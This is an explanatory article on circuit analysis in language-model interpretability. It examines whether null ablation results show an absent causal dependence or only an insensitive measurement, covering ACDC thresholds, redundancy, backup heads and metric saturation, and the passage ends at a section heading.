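# Telling an absent causal dependence from an insensitive measurement in circuit analysis

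## What an ablation experiment measures

Circuit analysis is a branch of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal computations. The main experimental tool of circuit analysis is ablation. A researcher replaces the activation of one internal component (the numbers it outputs for a given input) with a value that doesn't carry the activation's normal information about that input, runs the rest of the network, and records what changes. Often nothing changes, or too little to distinguish from noise. This null result may occur because the component has no influence on what the researcher recorded, or because the experiment couldn't show the influence it has.

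### Transformers and circuits

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the computation as a running sum. Each token position has a residual stream, which starts as the token's vector, and each layer adds its output to that stream. An attention layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head moves information from the stream at one token to the stream at another. An MLP layer (multilayer perceptron, a small network of artificial neurons) then processes each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into logits, one raw score for every token in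 the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Since heads and MLP layers only add to the residual stream, an experimenter can replace one term of the sum with another. All later layers then receive the altered sum. The resulting change in the logits combines the component's direct contribution with any changes in what the later layers compute.

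Researchers represent a network as a graph in which components are nodes and an edge joins two components when the output of one feeds the other. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for a particular behaviour. The full graph is dense because each component can read from every earlier one through the residual stream. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) counts about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads.

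### Indirect object identification

One of the most studied circuits comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examined how GPT-2 small continues prompts of the form "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the wrong one is "John", the subject. The prompts came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. The main measure was the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, which averaged 3.56 across 100,000 prompts. A difference of 3.56 means the model gives the right name about 35 times the probability of the wrong one.

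Their explanation has three main steps. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use this to steer later attention away from "John". Name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. With some supporting groups, the circuit has 26 heads. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all other attention heads, it still produced 87% of the full model's logit difference.

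GPT-2 small is tiny by present standards, but the task is still used as a test case, for instance in *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods. Published success rates for this model vary with how answers are scored. Wang and colleagues found that the model ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of prompts. Mueller and colleagues let the model generate its answer and report 92%, while *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7%. The prompts also differ, so scoring may not explain the whole gap.

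### The five choices

An ablation experiment requires five decisions: which component to switch off, what value to put in its place, which inputs to use, what to read out, and what state the rest of the network is in. Once these are settled, the average effect of ablating a component A is

effect(A) = E over x of [ m(M(x)) − m(M(x; A ← a)) ]

Here x is a prompt, E is the average over prompts, M(x) is the model's normal output, M(x; A ← a) is its output when the value a replaces the activation of A, and m is the readout. If m is the logit difference, a positive effect means that the ablation hurt performance on the task. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) reverses the subtraction because its m is a loss, for which higher is worse. M may be the intact model or one in which other components are already ablated, so the state of the rest of the network has no separate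 symbol.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, divide the decisions more finely, into six plus the choice of metric. They compared seven well-known studies on those six decisions and found that no two had made the same combination of choices.

Ablating a whole head changes what all later components receive from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one of them receives. A null result for one edge is therefore no evidence about the other edges from the same head. Similarly, if researchers ablate at only one token position, a null result is no evidence about the other positions.

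Ablation methods differ in the value they substitute for a component's activation. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a reference set of prompts, and resample ablation uses its activation on some other prompt. Optimal ablation, a later proposal, uses the constant that harms performance least. Zero is an arbitrary choice, and Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average activation as a fixed offset. Mean and resample ablation remove what varies across the reference prompts and keep what is constant, so the choice of prompts affects what information is removed. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. If they had averaged over the task's own prompts, the ablation would have kept the information that one name occurs twice, since that is true of every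 prompt.

Resample ablation is one form of activation patching, which means copying a component's activation from a run on one input into a run on another. The researcher runs a clean prompt, runs a corrupted prompt that lacks the feature of interest, and then repeats one of the two runs with the chosen activation copied in from the other. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction of copying determines what the experiment tests. Copying from the corrupted run into the clean one ("noising") tests whether the normal activation was necessary for the behaviour. Copying from the clean run into the corrupted one ("denoising") tests whether the normal activation is sufficient to restore it.

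The result of an ablation depends on the replacement value. On the indirect object task, Li and Janson measured the importance of each head and MLP layer in several ways and compared the resulting rankings with the one from counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from a copy of the same prompt with different random names. The rank correlation was 0.83 for both mean and resample ablation, but only 0.59 for zero ablation. Whole circuits can be more sensitive to the replacement value. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) used circuits whose discarded edges carry values from a corrupted prompt. Under mean ablation, two of its circuits for completing Python documentation scored 0.00, while a circuit for the same task in another model still scored 0.92.

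The inputs to an ablation experiment include the prompts on which the model runs and, in patching, the prompts that supply the replacement values. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, the duplicate token heads and the related induction heads provide information about where the repeated name first appeared. Replacing their outputs with values from sentences in which that position signal was altered lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads, which pass the signal on. Replacing the same outputs with values from sentences that repeat a different name at the same position produced less than 8% of that drop, because the position signal was unchanged. A researcher who had run only the second version could easily have dismissed these heads.

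Besides the logit difference, common readouts at the model's output are the probability of the right answer, accuracy, and the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. The KL divergence covers the whole next-token distribution, whereas the logit difference covers only two names and does not change when an ablation shifts both logits equally. This is one of several ways in which particular metrics can miss an effect. The readout can also be taken inside the network. For example, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest recording how much attention a name mover head pays to the indirect object, which would help find the components that control that head.

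**State of the rest of the network.** In the simplest experiment, everything else is intact and recomputes freely after the ablation, so other components can compensate and hide the ablated component's contribution. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup heads compensated. Similarly, in their preliminary tests, knocking out any single MLP layer other than the first left performance good, but knocking out all the MLP layers after the first left the model unable to do the task.

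An experiment can instead switch off everything outside a candidate circuit. The remaining components then compute on inputs that they would not receive in the intact model, a change that Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call context distortion in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. They compared pairs of equally large circuits using the usual score, which measures how close a circuit's output distribution is to the full model's. They counted how often the better score went to the circuit that reproduced the model's answers less well on new prompts. Among altered versions of the indirect object circuit, this happened in 6.1% of pairs under resampling, 19.5% under zero ablation and 24.7% under mean ablation. Their test on new prompts also uses resampling, which probably makes that method look better than it is. They then restored selected signals from the intact model in 100 cases where the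 wrong ranking had persisted, and the ranking reversed in 96. Because these cases were selected, the result shows that context can cause the error but not how often it does.

### How a null result becomes a claim

A single small effect is only a measurement until a researcher or an algorithm uses it to leave something out of the circuit, and then it becomes a claim about the network. The best-known algorithm that does this is ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Conmy and colleagues designed to automate the patching experiments that researchers had been running by hand.

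ACDC starts from the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each node it takes the incoming edges one at a time, overwrites the edge with its value on a corrupted prompt, and measures the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the reduced graph. It then applies a threshold rule:

delete edge e if D(G, H without e) − D(G, H) < τ

G is the full model, H is what remains of the graph at that point, D is the average KL divergence and τ (tau) is a threshold the researcher sets in advance. A deleted edge stays deleted while the algorithm tests the next one. The comment beside the deletion in the published pseudocode is "Edge is unimportant, remove permanently".

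The difference from the whole-circuit test on the indirect object task is considerable, although people describe both as ablating what lies outside the circuit.

| Choice | Wang and colleagues, test of the finished circuit | ACDC, single step |
|---|---|---|
| Component | All attention heads outside the circuit, by token position | One edge |
| Replacement value | Mean over three-name sentences from the same template | Value on a corrupted prompt |
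| Inputs | Prompts from 15 templates | Task prompts, each with a corrupted partner |
| Readout | Logit difference | KL divergence |
| Rest of the network | Circuit heads and all MLP layers compute normally | Previously deleted edges stay off |

ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small on a task where the model completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. Earlier manual work had already identified all 68, which is good evidence for the edges ACDC kept. For the other 99.8%, the run produced only null results, and readers of the finished diagram will tend to assume that the missing edges are uninvolved.

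The rule does not support that reading, partly because it permits a small effect at every deletion, and small effects accumulate. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on a copying task in five Pythia models, with thresholds between about 0.00025 and 0.0016. The circuits they used to select those thresholds diverged from the full models by 0.24 to 0.50, roughly 150 to 1,150 times the corresponding threshold. The thresholds were a compromise between small circuits and accurate ones. Moving to the next threshold up or down changed circuit size by a factor of two to three, so an edge can change from "involved" to "uninvolved" when only the threshold changes.

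The rule is also one-sided, because it deletes an edge whenever the score worsens by less than τ, even if the score improves. The indirect object circuit contains two negative name mover heads, which lower the correct name's logit, so patching them raises the logit difference. Conmy and colleagues report that ACDC failed to recover these heads when it optimised the logit difference, and that with the KL divergence it recovered them only at very small thresholds. Other experiments had already established that these heads influence the model's output.

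Makou and colleagues extracted circuits three times under each condition, with fresh samples of the same task, and obtained different sets of edges that performed the same computation about equally well. An edge missing from one run may therefore be present in the next, which is a further reason for caution. They interpret this to mean that several edges can do the same work, so each is dispensable as long as the algorithm keeps another.

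A circuit can score well as a whole while omitting heads that have a measurable effect, so testing the whole circuit does not settle whether the omitted parts matter. Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a simpler one that had no backup or negative heads, and the two came about equally close to the full model's logit difference. So when ablating a single edge or a group of heads gives a result of zero, we have to check which of the five choices in that experiment could have produced it.

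## What it means for a causal dependence to be absent

A researcher who leaves a component out of a circuit after a null result usually claims more than the experiment tested. How much more depends on what they mean by "no influence". In the strong sense, no change to the component could make a difference, whatever the rest of the network is doing. In the weak sense, changing the component makes no difference as long as everything else responds normally.

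### Strong and weak independence

Both senses have exact definitions in the theory of causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from other variables. An intervention replaces one of these functions with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. A neural network has this form, with activations as the variables, so the definitions apply to it.

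The strong sense corresponds to what David Galles and Judea Pearl called causal irrelevance in 1997, a definition that *Agent Incentives* (2021) restates. Adapted to a network, component B is strongly independent of component A over a set of inputs if

B(x; A ← a, W ← w) = B(x; A ← a′, W ← w)

for every input x in the set, every two values a and a′, every set W of other components and every setting w of that set. B(x; …) is the value of B when the network runs on x under the listed interventions, and B may also stand for the output or another readout. Weak independence leaves the other components alone:

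B(x; A ← a) = B(x)

for every x in the set and every value a.

Strong independence implies weak independence, but the reverse does not hold. Suppose that B = max(A₁, A₂), where A₁ and A₂ can each be 0 or 1 and both are 1 on every input in the set. Changing either one alone leaves B at 1, so B is weakly independent of each. But if we hold A₂ at 0, B equals A₁. Adding a single input on which A₂ is normally 0 would also end the weak independence from A₁, so we have to state the inputs when we claim independence.

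A claim that a causal dependence is absent also has to state which values the component may take. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) describes a case in which Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a full one. If Julie could only give a half or full dose, no single change would save Bob. If Jane gave him nothing, he would still get a full dose from Julie, and if Julie gave him half, Jane's half would complete the dose. If Julie could also have given him nothing, that change alone would save him. The rule for when Bob dies is the same in both versions. Researchers face a similar choice when they pick a replacement value for a component, and a null result with one value can become positive with another.

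A claim about causal dependence is more informative when it is limited to the values that the component takes on some realistic set of inputs. If every possible value were allowed, nearly every component would count as influential, because a large enough vector added to the residual stream would disturb almost any later computation.

Under either definition, one ablation tests only a small part of the claim that a dependence is absent. It tries one replacement value on the chosen prompts while the rest of the network responds freely, so it checks one instance of the weak claim per prompt. With 1,000 prompts and 1,000 possible replacement values, the weak claim about one attention head has a million instances. The strong claim has far more, because GPT-2 small has 143 other heads. Even if each could only be on or off, there would be about 10⁴³ settings of those heads for each of those million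 instances.

Dependence is much easier to establish than absence. If changing A changes B in even one case, by more than numerical rounding, then B depends on A. That case proves dependence in both senses if the other components were responding freely, but only in the strong sense if the researcher had to hold some of them at unusual values. Absence is a claim about all cases, so null results prove it only if they cover all the stated inputs and values. An average effect of zero may not show absence even in the cases tested, because effects can cancel. For example, an ablation has an average effect of zero if it raises the logit difference by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half.

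### Where a proof of absence is possible

Sometimes the structure of a network is enough to show that a causal dependence is absent. Halpern and Pearl note in *Causes and Explanations* that in a model without feedback, a variable can affect only its descendants, which are the variables reachable from it by following the graph's arrows. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) includes a more general result. If every path from X to Y passes through a set of variables Z, then X is causally irrelevant to Y once an intervention fixes Z. The proof relies only on the arrows, so the result holds for a network whatever its weights are.

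Some components in a transformer have no path to certain others. Within one forward pass, which is a single run from input to output, later layers read from earlier ones but not the reverse, so an ablation in layer 9 can't change an activation in layer 4. In models that generate text from left to right, a causal mask also stops attention heads from reading later tokens, so a component at the twelfth token can't affect anything at the eighth. Both restrictions apply only within a single pass. Once the model has produced a token, that token becomes part of the next input, and a late layer can affect early layers at the new position through it.

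By the same theorem, an experiment's design can guarantee a null result. If a researcher holds the entire residual stream after layer 6 at its normal values, at every token position, then no component in the first six layers can change the output. The measured effect of each of those components would be zero, whatever it does in an ordinary run.

For most other pairs the residual stream provides a path, so exact independence is unlikely. Trained weights are rarely exactly zero, and a change in one term of the residual sum will usually move the logits in some decimal place. The useful claim is that the influence is smaller than a stated amount:

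|m(M(x)) − m(M(x; A ← a))| < δ

for the stated prompts x and replacement values a, with the rest of the network in a stated condition. Here m is the readout and δ is the equivalence margin, the size below which the researcher has decided in advance to treat an effect as negligible. Researchers often put the bound on the average effect instead, which is a weaker claim because large effects on individual prompts may cancel. If the other components respond freely, either version limits only weak dependence. A component may satisfy it and still have a large effect when something else in the network changes.

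### Overdetermination

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that this gap between weak and strong dependence leads circuit research to miss causes in predictable ways. Most causal methods in interpretability rely on a counterfactual theory of causation, which the philosopher David Lewis gave its modern form. Lewis defined an event E as causally dependent on an event C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. In an ablation study, the normal run shows what happens with C, and the ablated run shows what happens without it. Lewis considered such dependence sufficient for causation but not necessary.

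In the standard counterexample, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. The rocks arrive at the same moment, and the bottle would still have shattered if only one of them had thrown. By the counterfactual test, neither throw made a difference, although it would be odd to conclude that neither rock had anything to do with the bottle breaking. This is called overdetermination, where several causes are active together and each is enough for the effect.

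Mueller's argument about neural networks runs as follows:

1. Studies that ablate components one at a time count a component as a cause only if changing it alone changes the result.
2. When two active components are each sufficient, changing either one alone leaves the result the same, or nearly so.
3. Redundancy is common in neural networks.
4. Such studies therefore miss some real causes, and nobody knows how many or of what kind.

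The second premise does not require an exact either-or rule. Mueller's example is a pair of neurons that both raise the activation of a later component B, which levels off once one of them is active. Suppose, for illustration, that

B = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = 10A₁ + 10A₂ − 5

and that both neurons have the value 1. B is then almost exactly 1. Setting either neuron to 0 lowers B only to 0.993, while setting both to 0 lowers it to 0.007. A researcher who tests them one at a time with a threshold of 0.01 would discard both.

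This kind of redundancy may also occur only on certain prompts. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both feeding a component that predicts country names. The two neurons may be interchangeable on a narrow set of questions, but more varied questions would reveal the difference between them. Varying the prompts therefore addresses the problem directly, unlike adding more prompts of the same kind.

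Another of Mueller's remedies is to activate components as well as ablate them. In the example above, starting with both neurons at 0 and switching one on raises B from 0.007 to 0.993, so each neuron's effect is clear. But activation can't replace ablation. If the constant in z were −15 instead of −5, B would be high only with both neurons on. Ablating either would then have a large effect, and activating one alone would have almost none. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching in both directions for this reason.

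The argument's weak point is its third premise. Mueller cites studies that found redundancy in pretrained models, and notes that engineers can prune models, or train smaller ones to imitate them, without losing much performance. These results show that a network can work with fewer parts, but not that the removed parts were active and sufficient at the same time, since a part that did nothing would be just as easy to prune. Li and Janson give a reason to expect more redundancy in models trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and so rewards spreading the same computation over several components.

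Mueller wrote in 2024 that simultaneous overdetermination had not yet been shown in large language models, although earlier work had shown that it was possible. He also wrote that when several components promote the same result, their contributions usually add up, so removing any one of them has a measurable effect. His conclusion about missed causes therefore depends on how often contributions level off instead of adding up, which his paper doesn't measure.

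### Preemption

If Suzy's rock arrives slightly before Billy's and shatters the bottle, Billy's rock arrives too late to hit it, though it would have been enough to shatter the bottle. This is preemption, in which one cause produces the effect before a backup cause can. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) treats preemption and overdetermination as the two basic patterns for testing a method of finding causes.

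Preemption is known to occur in neural networks. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that take over when the name mover heads are removed. Mueller classes these heads, along with other forms of self-repair, as preemption.

An experimenter who records only the final outcome can't distinguish preemption from overdetermination:

| Who throws | Bottle, in both cases | Billy's rock hits, if the rocks arrive together | Billy's rock hits, if Suzy's arrives first |
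|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Shatters | Yes | No |
| Only Billy | Shatters | Yes | Yes |
| Only Suzy | Shatters | No | No |
| Neither | Stays whole | No | No |

The two cases differ only in whether Billy's rock hits in the top row. Halpern and Pearl conclude more generally that we can identify the real cause from a model only if it contains a variable whose value depends on which cause was at work. For a network, this means recording the suspected backup's activity in the normal run as well as after the ablation.

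Mueller writes that a simple ablation would detect the component in Suzy's position but miss the one in Billy's until Suzy's is removed. This is right about Billy's component, but the ablation detects Suzy's only if the backup compensates incompletely. In the story, the bottle would shatter even without Suzy's throw, so the test misses the throw that broke it. GPT-2 small is close to full compensation, since knocking out all its name mover heads causes only a 5% drop, which a coarse threshold would miss.

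### Testing dependence under contingencies

Halpern and Pearl keep the counterfactual test but allow it to run under a contingency, in which some other variables are set to chosen values. In their example of overdetermination, two arsonists each drop a lit match in a dry forest, and either match alone would burn the forest down. If the second match is unlit, the fire depends on the first, so the first match is a cause. The second is a cause by the same reasoning. The equivalent in circuit analysis is to ablate one of two redundant components and then test the other.

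If every contingency were allowed, Billy's late throw would be a cause too, because the bottle depends on it whenever Suzy doesn't throw. Halpern and Pearl therefore exclude contingencies that interfere with the actual process. They check for this partly by returning other variables to their actual values and seeing whether the effect still occurs. If Suzy doesn't throw and "Billy's rock hits" is returned to its actual value of no, the bottle stays whole, so Billy's throw fails the check and is not a cause.

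*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) simplifies the rule by allowing other variables to be frozen only at the values they actually had. Freezing "Billy's rock hits" at no and removing Suzy's throw leaves the bottle whole, so her throw is a cause. In a network, this corresponds to ablating a component while holding its possible backups at their activations from the normal run, so they can't take over.

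The new rule gives a different result for simultaneous overdetermination. Freezing the second arsonist's match at its actual value keeps it lit, so the fire doesn't depend on the first match alone. The two matches together are a cause, and each is only part of it. A researcher using this rule has to ablate both components together to find either. The two definitions so differ on whether a redundant component is a cause in its own right. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to prove any definition right, and he thinks the most anyone can do is show that a definition is useful.

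Strong dependence is broader than both, since it allows any contingency at all, so Billy's late throw easily qualifies. This breadth suits the question of what a component could do, which Halpern and Pearl call prospective. Their own definitions address the retrospective question of what produced the result on a particular occasion. A backup head that stays inactive on a prompt can influence the output in the prospective sense without having caused anything on that prompt. A circuit diagram that includes the head should make clear whether it shows what components could do or what they did on that prompt.

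### Chains of dependence

A component can also go undetected when nothing is redundant. In an example by the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. Ducking depends on the boulder, because the hiker would otherwise have walked on, and survival depends on ducking. But survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived without it. Dependence can therefore hold at each step of a chain without holding from one end to the other, which means it is not transitive.

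It fails here because the boulder affects survival in two ways that cancel out. It threatens the hiker, and it prompts the movement that removes the threat. In a similar case from Halpern and Pearl, one dose of a medicine cures Billy and two doses kill him, and Tuesday's doctor will treat him only if Monday's doctor hasn't. Billy lives whether or not he gets the medicine on Monday, so his survival is weakly independent of Monday's treatment. If an intervention forces Tuesday's doctor to treat him regardless, Monday's treatment becomes fatal.

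Mueller cites Halpern's result that dependence is sure to carry through a chain from A to B to C if A can bring about every value of B and B lies on every path from A to C. He considers this unlikely in neural networks, because many neurons jointly determine the value of B and the number of alternative paths grows exponentially with the distance between layers. The exception is a bottleneck such as the whole residual stream, which is too coarse to explain much. Researchers therefore can't assume transitivity. But dependence can still carry through when these conditions don't hold, so we can't infer from this argument how often chains in trained networks fail.

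In a circuit diagram, an arrow from A to B and another from B to the output don't establish that A affects the output. An algorithm that keeps only components that affect the output will also drop some that are essential to producing B. Mueller recommends reading each arrow as a claim only about the two nodes it connects.

### The succession case in Pythia-70M

Mueller illustrates the second problem with Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Marks and colleagues (2024), including Mueller, had studied how the model continues numbered lists, such as by predicting "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. They described a circuit made of sparse features, which are directions in activation space extracted by a separately trained network called a sparse autoencoder. Researchers use these features because they tend to be easier to interpret than neurons. The circuit combined two mechanisms, one that copied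 earlier elements of the list and one that promoted the next item in a sequence. The second mechanism appeared in an attention feature in layer 3 (the fourth layer, since counting starts at 0). That feature had no incoming arrows, so the circuit did not show how the model computed it.

Mueller reran the method with a different target. Instead of a score for the predicted token, he used the activation of the succession feature itself. The new circuit contained features and arrows that were missing from the old one, including a chain that builds up the idea of a sequence:

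- features in layer 0 detect particular numbers;
- features in layer 1 detect series of numbers in any order;
- features in layer 2 detect increasing series.

In a parallel chain, features that respond to every comma feed others that respond only to commas in lists of numbers. The result also narrowed the interpretation of the succession feature, which responds mainly to numerical sequences.

These upstream features had been missing from the output circuit even though they help drive a component in it. This is good evidence that an output target can hide the origins of an intermediate result, but weaker evidence for non-transitivity in the strict sense. Mueller used gradients to estimate the effects of nearly 600,000 features instead of ablating each one, and kept the features whose estimated effects exceeded a threshold. A feature missing from the original circuit may therefore have had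 a small effect on the output rather than none. Thresholds for the two targets are also hard to compare, because changes in feature activations and token scores are in different units. Mueller calls the case an anecdote.

Internal targets also have drawbacks. The new circuit included features that respond inside numbered citations, which probably reflect the texts in the sample more than how the model counts. If researchers kept every local dependence, the diagram would soon become too large to interpret. Mueller suggests using more varied data to filter out such features and checking the circuit on separate data that differ in controlled ways. He accepts that an output target may be enough for someone who only wants to edit or prune a model.

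### Two objections

Mueller argues that components may not be missed at random, in response to the objection that missing a few is acceptable when there are so many to search. If networks encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, a method that misses redundant components will repeatedly miss the same kinds. A larger study would then have the same bias, but researchers would be more confident in its results. This is a sound reason not to treat the missing components as a random sample, although he offers no evidence about which kinds of information are most affected.

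Another objection is that the bottle and the hiker are all-or-nothing cases, whereas a neural network is continuous, so a redundant component should still have a small effect that a precise measurement should find. Mueller answers that a small effect is easy to overlook, and that A can have almost no effect on the output even when A strongly affects B and B strongly affects the output. Mueller adds that researchers turn continuous effects back into yes-or-no verdicts when they apply a threshold.

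The thresholds are a problem, as Dyrkolbotn's poison case shows. If Jane gives Bob 1% of a lethal dose and Julie gives him all of it, many people would hesitate to call Jane a cause of his death. They would not hesitate if Jane gave him 99%, and no percentage in between is an obvious threshold. Dyrkolbotn prefers to talk about causal contributions, which don't require a threshold. In circuit analysis, that would mean reporting the size of each effect with its uncertainty, instead of only listing the components that passed a threshold.

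But the objection is partly right. Although continuity doesn't remove the problem of redundancy, it does mean that a readout taken before the effect levels off can often reveal contributions that are hidden in the output. In the example with two neurons, ablating one lowers B by less than 0.01, yet it lowers z, the quantity that B is computed from, from 15 to 5. A researcher who records z will see each neuron's contribution without having to guess which other neuron to ablate. Mueller's own observation that contributions in networks usually add up also supports this.

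### Components that can be removed without loss

Suppose a researcher has done all this carefully and finds that the model performs a task equally well without a component. Researchers still disagree about whether that component matters to the task.

Li and Janson define a component's importance by how well the model could have done without it. They replace the component's value with one that carries no information about the input, keep everything else in the model the same, and use the replacement that does the least harm. They reason that any additional harm comes from the replacement misleading later layers, not from losing the component. On this view, if some uninformative constant leaves performance intact, the task doesn't need the component and its importance is zero. They concede that they have no entirely precise definition of importance, which they describe as a summary of many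 causal effects.

The alternative is to ask which mechanism actually runs. Suzy's throw broke the bottle, even though the bottle would have broken without her. Halpern makes a similar point about a forest fire with two sufficient causes, a dropped match and a lightning strike. If the model includes variables for how the fire started, the lightning becomes a cause under his definition, not just part of one, because without it the fire would have started by a different mechanism. Someone who asks how a network computes its answer is already asking about such variables.

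Li and Janson acknowledge that their method may activate mechanisms that the intact model wasn't using for the task, especially where several routes lead to the same answer. They doubt that this happens much on complex tasks, because a network that kept many dormant mechanisms would be wasting capacity. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are a counterexample, though on a simple task, which Li and Janson also use. How common such mechanisms are in larger models and on harder tasks has to be measured.

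Much of the disagreement comes from differences in purpose. Lost performance is the right measure for pruning a model or predicting the effect of removing a component, but it can be badly misleading when the goal is to explain how the intact model reaches its answer. Removing the name mover heads reduces performance only slightly, yet in the normal run they supply the answer. The distinction also matters for predictions about new inputs, because a backup that compensates on the tested prompts may not do so on others. A null result from an ordinary ablation therefore supports the claim that a component is dispensable under the tested conditions. To claim that the component plays no part in the computation, a researcher also has to rule out compensation by other parts of the model.

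## How an output metric can miss a real effect

An ablation can appear to do nothing because other components compensate for it, or because the output changes in a way that the chosen metric doesn't detect. GPT-2 small assigns a logit to each of about 50,000 tokens, and an output metric reduces them to a single number. Since many different outputs give the same number, a null result only rules out changes that would have altered that number.

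### One ablation under five metrics

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities as follows:

P(w) = e^z(w) / Σ e^z(v)

Here z(w) is the logit of word w, and the sum runs over every word v in the vocabulary. For a prompt whose right answer is "Mary" and whose chosen wrong answer is "John", the most common output metrics are:

- logit difference, z(Mary) − z(John);
- probability, P(Mary);
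- log probability, ln P(Mary);
- accuracy, which is 1 if "Mary" has the highest logit and 0 otherwise;
- KL divergence, Σ P(v) ln[P(v)/P′(v)], where P is the normal distribution and P′ is the distribution after the ablation.

With natural logarithms, the unit of KL divergence is the nat.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, and the logits in the normal run are 10 for "Mary", 6 for "John" and 7 for "the". One ablation lowers the logits of both names by 2, as might happen if the component signals that a name should come next. Another ablation leaves the logit for "Mary" unchanged, raises "John" by 1 and lowers "the" by 1.

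| Metric | Normal run | Both names lowered by 2 | "John" raised by 1, "the" lowered by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Probability of "Mary" | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Log probability of "Mary" | −0.07 | −0.33 | −0.07 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| KL divergence from the normal run | 0 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

Lowering the logits of both names equally raises the probability of "the" from 0.05 to 0.27, which is a large change in the output. But the logit difference between the names stays at exactly 4, and "Mary" remains the top answer. Noise doesn't cause this null result, so running more prompts of the same kind wouldn't correct it.

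In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) recommend the logit difference partly because it would exclude an attention head that raises the logits of all names. They would not include such a head in the circuit for indirect object identification. This is reasonable if the question is how the model chooses between two names. A null result then supports the narrow claim that the component doesn't favour "Mary" over "John", not the much broader claim that it has no influence on the output.

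The probability and log probability of the right answer don't change when probability only moves from one wrong answer to another, because they depend only on the right answer's logit and the combined weight of everything else. A component that specifically suppresses "John" could therefore go undetected if other wrong answers gained the probability that "John" lost.

Accuracy can change only when the model's top-ranked word changes. KL divergence detects both ablations, but it doesn't show whether an ablation made the right answer more or less likely. For example, raising both names' logits by 2 would make the right answer more likely, and the KL divergence would still be positive, at 0.05.

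None of the five metrics changes when the same amount is added to every logit, because the probabilities stay the same. This is harmless for next-token prediction. The logit of "Mary" would change, but Heimersheim and Nanda point out that single logits have an arbitrary baseline because such shifts don't affect the probabilities.

### Saturation

A metric may respond to a particular kind of change and still barely move, because it is already near its limit. If there are only two possible answers and the logit difference is d, the probability of the right one is

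P = 1/(1 + e^(−d))

A fall in d from 10 to 8 lowers P from 0.99995 to 0.99966, a change of about 0.0003. The same fall of 2, from 1 to −1, lowers P from 0.73 to 0.27. A researcher who ignores changes in P below 0.01 would dismiss the component in the first case and treat it as important in the second, although it lowered the logit difference by 2 in both.

Switching to another probability-based metric doesn't help much here. When d falls from 10 to 8, the log probability also falls by only 0.0003, the KL divergence is 0.0002 nats, and accuracy is unchanged. Agreement between these four metrics would therefore be weak evidence that there is no effect, because all four saturate when d is large. When the right answer is very unlikely, however, its log probability changes almost one for one with its logit, while its probability stays close to zero.

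Heimersheim and Nanda argue that logits are a more natural unit for a transformer than probabilities, because the logit difference is a nearly linear function of the residual stream, apart from a normalisation step before the output. A component that always writes −1 to the logit of a repeated name therefore adds 1 to the logit difference, whatever the other components contribute. Its effect on the probability, however, depends on the starting probability. In their illustration, adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. They acknowledge that the argument is weaker for components whose output depends on how confident the model already is.

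In one patching experiment, GPT-2 medium completed the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The rank of the right answer changed only around layer 15, when it moved into the top places. Around layer 17, a modest rise in the logit difference produced a jump in probability, and the log probability levelled off after that layer.

Accuracy has this problem most severely, because it changes only when the logit difference crosses zero. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 and four heads each contribute 1 to it. Ablating any one of them leaves the right answer on top, so accuracy doesn't change, although ablating all four would reverse the answer. Averaging over prompts helps only if some of them have a logit difference close to zero. Heimersheim and Nanda still consider accuracy suitable for checking whether a finished circuit gets the answer right. They object to using it to search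 for components, since each one may contribute only part of the effect.

Attention heads inside the network also use softmax to calculate how much weight each token receives. Attention can saturate in the same way, which is a particular problem for gradient estimates.

### Effects that disappear in the average

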